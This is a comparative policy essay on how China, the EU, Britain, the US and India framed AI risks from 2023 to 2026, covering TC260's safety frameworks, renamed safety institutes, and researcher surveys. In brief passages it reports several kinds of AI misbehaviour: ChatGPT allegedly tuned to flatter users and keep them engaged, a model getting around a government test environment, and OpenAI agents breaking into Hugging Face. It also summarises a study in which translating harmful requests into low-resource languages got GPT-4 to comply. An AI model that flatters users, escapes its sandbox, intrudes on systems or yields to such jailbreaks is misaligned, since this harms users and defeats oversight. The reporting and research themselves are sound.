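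Public officials have treated sycophancy as a consumer protection issue. On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, claiming that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) connects the suits with the states' earlier scrutiny of social media, which led to an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety.

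*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had built protections many other AI products lack. The company also faced dozens of private lawsuits. The claims in these suits are allegations, and some may concern older versions of ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether the newer tests work.

The lawsuits and investigations may produce better evidence about the original decision. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention. If those records include what managers wrote before HH's release, they could show whether anyone linked the higher return rate to the flattery.

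## 2023 to 2026: how countries differ in the AI failures they prepare for

Governments face much the same AI models but prepare for different failures. China's binding rules mostly concern what a chatbot may say. The European Union's rules mostly concern whether a product is safe and respects people's rights. Britain has no general AI law but funds a government institute to look for dangerous abilities in new models. As in Jasanoff and Kim's comparison of countries' nuclear policies, these differences may come from a country's ideas about technology, but they may also come from its economy, its existing laws or whoever holds office.

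The differences between countries are easy to exaggerate. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach's *Talking AI into Being* (2022) compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which predate ChatGPT. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, all four governments described AI as unavoidable and disruptive, and concluded that such an uncertain future needed state leadership, but their visions of that future diverged along political, cultural and economic lines. Bareis and Katzenbach also argued that such strategies lock a country into its chosen course, because investments require returns and people expect governments to keep their promises.

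Governments write their AI strategies partly to attract money and talent, so the documents reflect their hopes more than their fears. Regulations, required tests and the responsibilities of public institutes are better evidence of which failures they prepare for.

### China's single word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) explains the difference with a rule of thumb from the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system.

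Engineers might argue that a self-driving car is safe because it has a safeguard for every hazard they have identified. That argument would fail if an attacker got past the security check on software updates and installed an update that changed how the car perceives obstacles. Zhao worries that reviewers who have only the word *anquan* for both safety and security will ask whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask how the update system resists attack. Chinese engineers know the difference, but they have to explain it each time, and forms and databases seldom record it. Zhao gives no example of a review that failed for this reason, and English speakers may not ask both questions even though they have two words.

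The word *anquan* also appears in the Chinese phrase for national security, which in official use includes the Communist Party's hold on power. An official who asks whether a chatbot is *anquan* may therefore want to know whether it could injure someone, whether hackers could break into it, or whether it might criticize the Party.

The last question has had the most influence on binding rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to make sure the answers reflect "core socialist values". In early 2024, a standards committee called TC260 spelled out how. Providers must monitor what users type, using keyword lists and other filters. They must also test the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. They use a second set of questions to check that the model refuses what it should, and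 a third to check that it doesn't refuse too much, because a model that avoided every mention of politics would be safe for the company but useless.

In the same requirements, TC260 told companies to pay close attention to AI's long-term risks, as *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) notes. But TC260 set no pass mark for those risks.

### How loss of control entered the Chinese framework

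TC260 gave the long-term risks more space that September in its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The English version translates *anquan* as "safety", while China Media Project (2024), which studies Chinese official language, wrote about the framework's principles of "AI security". The framework separates risks inherent in AI from risks in how people use it. It includes the risk that future AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Most of that list resembles Omohundro's "drives", although his argument does not require a machine to be self-aware.

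Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that experts from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed, along with universities and government-linked laboratories. It covers nearly 30 risks and says much more than the first version about three subjects:

- *Open models*: a flaw in a freely available model can spread to everything people build on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes.
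- *Work*: AI reduces the value of labour, and demand for traditional workers may fall sharply.
- *Catastrophe*: terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from AI, and people could lose control of the systems themselves.

TC260 recommended guarding against loss of control by having people make the final decision at critical stages and by providing "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for emergencies. These measures would help with a machine that malfunctions, but less with one that can disable its own off switch.

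Neither version is legally binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after the first framework, and rules on labelling AI-made content were in force by the following autumn. In May 2026 China's internet regulator and other agencies issued AI agent guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)). In July President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control".

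Other officials were working on more ordinary failures. That same month, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led effort to test models for problems such as data leaks and invented facts. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's infrastructure. He was concerned about American companies' products rather than AI acting on its own.

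### Domestic fears, foreign ideas or better models?

Foreign ideas probably best explain why loss of control appeared when it did. Chinese officials attended the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, and TC260's remark about long-term risks came about four months later. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and seeking power. Both reappeared in the framework six months later, though no AI system had caused a disaster of that kind in the meantime.

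The exchange has continued. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes contributions from xAI adviser Dan Hendrycks, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Chinese government think tank, and officials from Britain, India, South Korea and the EU. Hong Yanqing, a Chinese legal scholar, told China Daily that version 2.0 brought China closer to international norms.

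But a government can adopt a foreign idea for its own reasons. Sheehan and Singer think TC260 wrote the second framework mainly for Chinese readers. TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, although a United Nations meeting the following week would have given it a larger foreign audience. They also point out that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the internet regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily (2025). The word *anquan* covers all three, so an official responsible for stability could treat preventing human extinction as part of the same job.

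Changes in the technology explain the new passages on open models better than they explain the older passage on loss of control. Chinese companies released many open models between the two versions. By August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also provided direct evidence by getting around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents and finds considerable agreement on problems such as unreliable systems and a lack of transparency. The study cannot show how much the two countries disagree, because it was meant to suggest topics for talks and analyzes only subjects with strong or moderate overlap. The agreement it does find could mean that similar AI systems lead to similar worries in both countries.

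### Chinese laboratories and companies

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced AI models. The laboratory then used it to test models from several developers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the results in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, automated AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. A model rated green is suitable for ordinary use with monitoring, one rated yellow needs stronger safeguards, and one rated red should not go ahead until its developers have reduced the danger.

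No model was rated red, but most were rated yellow for persuasion because they could effectively change people's minds. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months earlier. The Shanghai researchers measured it, although it is much easier to show that a model can persuade someone in an experiment than that it could cause a catastrophe.

The laboratory depends on state support and does not compete for customers as Alibaba does, so its priorities may not be typical. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that American laboratories defined and tested for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese ones acknowledged the practice but had not systematically adopted it. A professor from China interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave one explanation, that Chinese companies "just want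 to use AI to make some money". This is one person's impression, and the study describes its international evidence as limited. It also found similar scepticism about an intelligence explosion among researchers in Germany and Britain.

Some companies have since moved closer to the Shanghai approach. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has five contributors from Concordia AI and three from the model developer Z.AI. Personal contacts may have spread the list of dangers here too, as they probably did among American companies.

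Chinese scientists do not all agree with their government or one another. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, who led state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai and were among the country's most outspoken scientists on safety. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) asked 1,028 students at China's two leading universities about AI. Eighty per cent expected it to do more good than harm. The students worried most about surveillance, which a Chinese regulator would be unlikely to rank first, then about misinformation and existential risk.

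### Two institutes change their names

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during a summit that Chinese officials attended. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Zhao opens with this change because a Chinese translator would have to use *anquan* for both "safety" and "security".

The government also narrowed the institute's remit when it changed the name. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It did keep working on the risk of AI systems escaping human control, and the test environment that Kimi K3 got around was the institute's.

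The United States also set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within its standards agency, NIST. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to evaluate "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, look for hidden dangers in foreign models, and resist what he considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

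Politics explains why the American and British governments dropped the subject of discrimination by software better than severity or tractability does, because software had become neither less discriminatory since 2023 nor harder to test for discrimination. Trump had taken office in January 2025 promising fewer rules and an end to what his administration called ideological bias in AI. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration and renamed its institute three days later. The British government said the declaration had not dealt adequately with national security, so it may have been following its own priorities as well as Washington's.

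### Four American positions in ten weeks

Trump's statements about AI changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press). Less than three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner). In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg).

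American culture did not change four times in ten weeks. Public attention to extinction risk had surged after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, which may have made it harder to repeat the word "hoax". Competition with China stayed important throughout, and it is a reason both to avoid slowing American companies and to have intelligence officials watch the technology closely.

Not everyone in the United States shared the federal government's position either. California had required large developers to address loss of control since January, and eight states were suing OpenAI over sycophancy. The United States declined to endorse the second *International AI Safety Report* when it came out in early 2026, although the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, said American officials had commented on earlier drafts.

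### Product safety and systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to AI a method Europe already used for lifts and toys, in which a manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. The Act bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets stricter rules for *high-risk* uses, including software that helps select employees, mark exams or decide who receives public benefits. Developers must consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and check their data for bias that could lead to discrimination. The American hospital program would probably count as high-risk if a public health service in Europe used it.

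The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended use, which did not suit a model with thousands of uses. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they added separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

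An official can check how much computing was used to train a model before anyone knows what the model can do, but that amount becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. Suppose a model takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train, five times the threshold. If new methods need only a tenth of the computing, an equally capable model will take 5 × 10^24 operations and fall below the threshold. The Commission can still place such a model under the stricter rules if it notices the model.

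European law deals with discrimination mainly through rules on uses, and with loss of control through rules on models. The four mandatory subjects in the code of practice for the largest models are weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control; discrimination is not among them. Fairness and safety researchers had already formed separate communities when legislators wrote these rules, and companies can now assign the two subjects to different legal teams.

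More than one European view lay behind the result. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study by Onur Bakiner (2023), who read 302 responses to the draft Act. He found that different groups understood AI's dangers in conflicting ways and often disagreed with legislators about what the law should do.

EU legislators acted fastest on AI failures that were easy to see. A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. It also banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. That ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. The winter before the amendment, xAI's Grok had produced sexualized images of real women and children at users' request. Failures in high-risk systems can be harder to notice.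 For example, an applicant whom a hiring program rejects unfairly may never find out.

The United States had acted against the same abuse in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Although the two governments disagreed about most AI regulation, both considered this harm serious enough for a law. They differed more in legal method than in what they feared, since Europe banned a product while the United States punished publication.

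### What India put first

Britain built the 2023 summit around the dangers of the most advanced models. When India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, it chose the themes of people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, inclusion, science, economic development and access to computing power.

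Countries prepare for different AI failures partly because most companies that build the largest models are American or Chinese. An Indian official has little power over how OpenAI trains its next model, but can influence whether farmers and schools benefit from it. Researchers from the *global majority* (Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most people live) have also argued that the usual lists of dangers leave out failures that matter to them.

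India put better language coverage on its agenda as a matter of inclusion, but it also helps prevent misuse. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and two colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got GPT-4 to help, compared with less than 1% for the English originals. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the experiment shows why testing only in English can miss a failure that also affects English speakers, since anyone can use a translation program.

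Labour conditions are another concern. *Time* reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. Testing the finished model would have shown that the filter worked, but not how the workers were treated.

A third concern is dependence on foreign models. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024) reviews several regions and concludes that Western countries emphasize privacy, surveillance and ethics, while African and Asian countries worry more about technological dependence, state control and jobs. These groups are broad, and "Asia" includes both China, which exports models, and countries that import them. Still, the worry about dependence has a practical basis. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July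 2026, Hugging Face used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. Hugging Face could download an alternative, but a hospital or ministry that has built its services around one foreign company's model may find it much harder to switch.

News coverage offers a rough check on which dangers official lists omit. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines reporting from 27 countries and identifies risks that safety benchmarks and risk frameworks cover less prominently. Editors choose stories they think readers want, and the study's six regions do not include South America. But journalists are more likely than benchmark designers to interview people harmed by AI.

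### What surveys can say about researchers in different countries

If governments' priorities reflected national cultures, AI researchers in different countries should have different worries too, but there is surprisingly little evidence on whether they do. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and they analyzed responses from 4,260 of them (4.3%). Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

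One survey asked respondents what one thing about AI worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. About 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported a median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, based on a 2023 survey that about 15% of those contacted answered. The two results are compatible because the first question allowed only one worry, and someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud.

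O'Donovan and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of worries by country, but they found no substantial difference between researchers in Britain and the rest on any major issue. Gender and expectations about human-level AI mattered more. Eight percent of women named bias, compared with 4% of men, and people who thought human-level AI was inevitable were about five times as likely as those who did not to name existential risk or alignment.

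The sample supports few national comparisons. The survey was only in English. About a quarter of those who gave a country worked in the United States and 8%, or roughly 300 people, in China. Forty-five low- and middle-income countries, not counting China and India, had fewer than 300 respondents between them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) drew on an even narrower group. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds, seeing one another's reasons between rounds. They gave the highest severity ratings to AI with dangerous capabilities and to competition between developers. They put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years at 21.5%, though a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. But 43% of the panel came from North America and 36% from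 Europe, compared with 8% (about 22 people) from Asia and 1% (about three) from Africa. The study is a useful guide to what well-connected Western experts feared, but its sample, described as "international" in the title, cannot establish what Africans feared.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews studies of people who build AI for companies, more than half of which recruited participants in the United States. In one study in the review, some practitioners worried that big data would worsen racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more hopeful and expected it to reduce income gaps between regions. This difference could reflect Chinese culture, or simply that the gap between Shanghai and the poorer interior is a familiar political issue in China.

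Government documents are an even less reliable guide to what a population thinks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares public preferences in seven countries. People in Britain, India, Brazil, Germany and South Africa preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Yet Britain's government refused to sign the Paris declaration, and China's government proposed a world organization for AI in July 2025.
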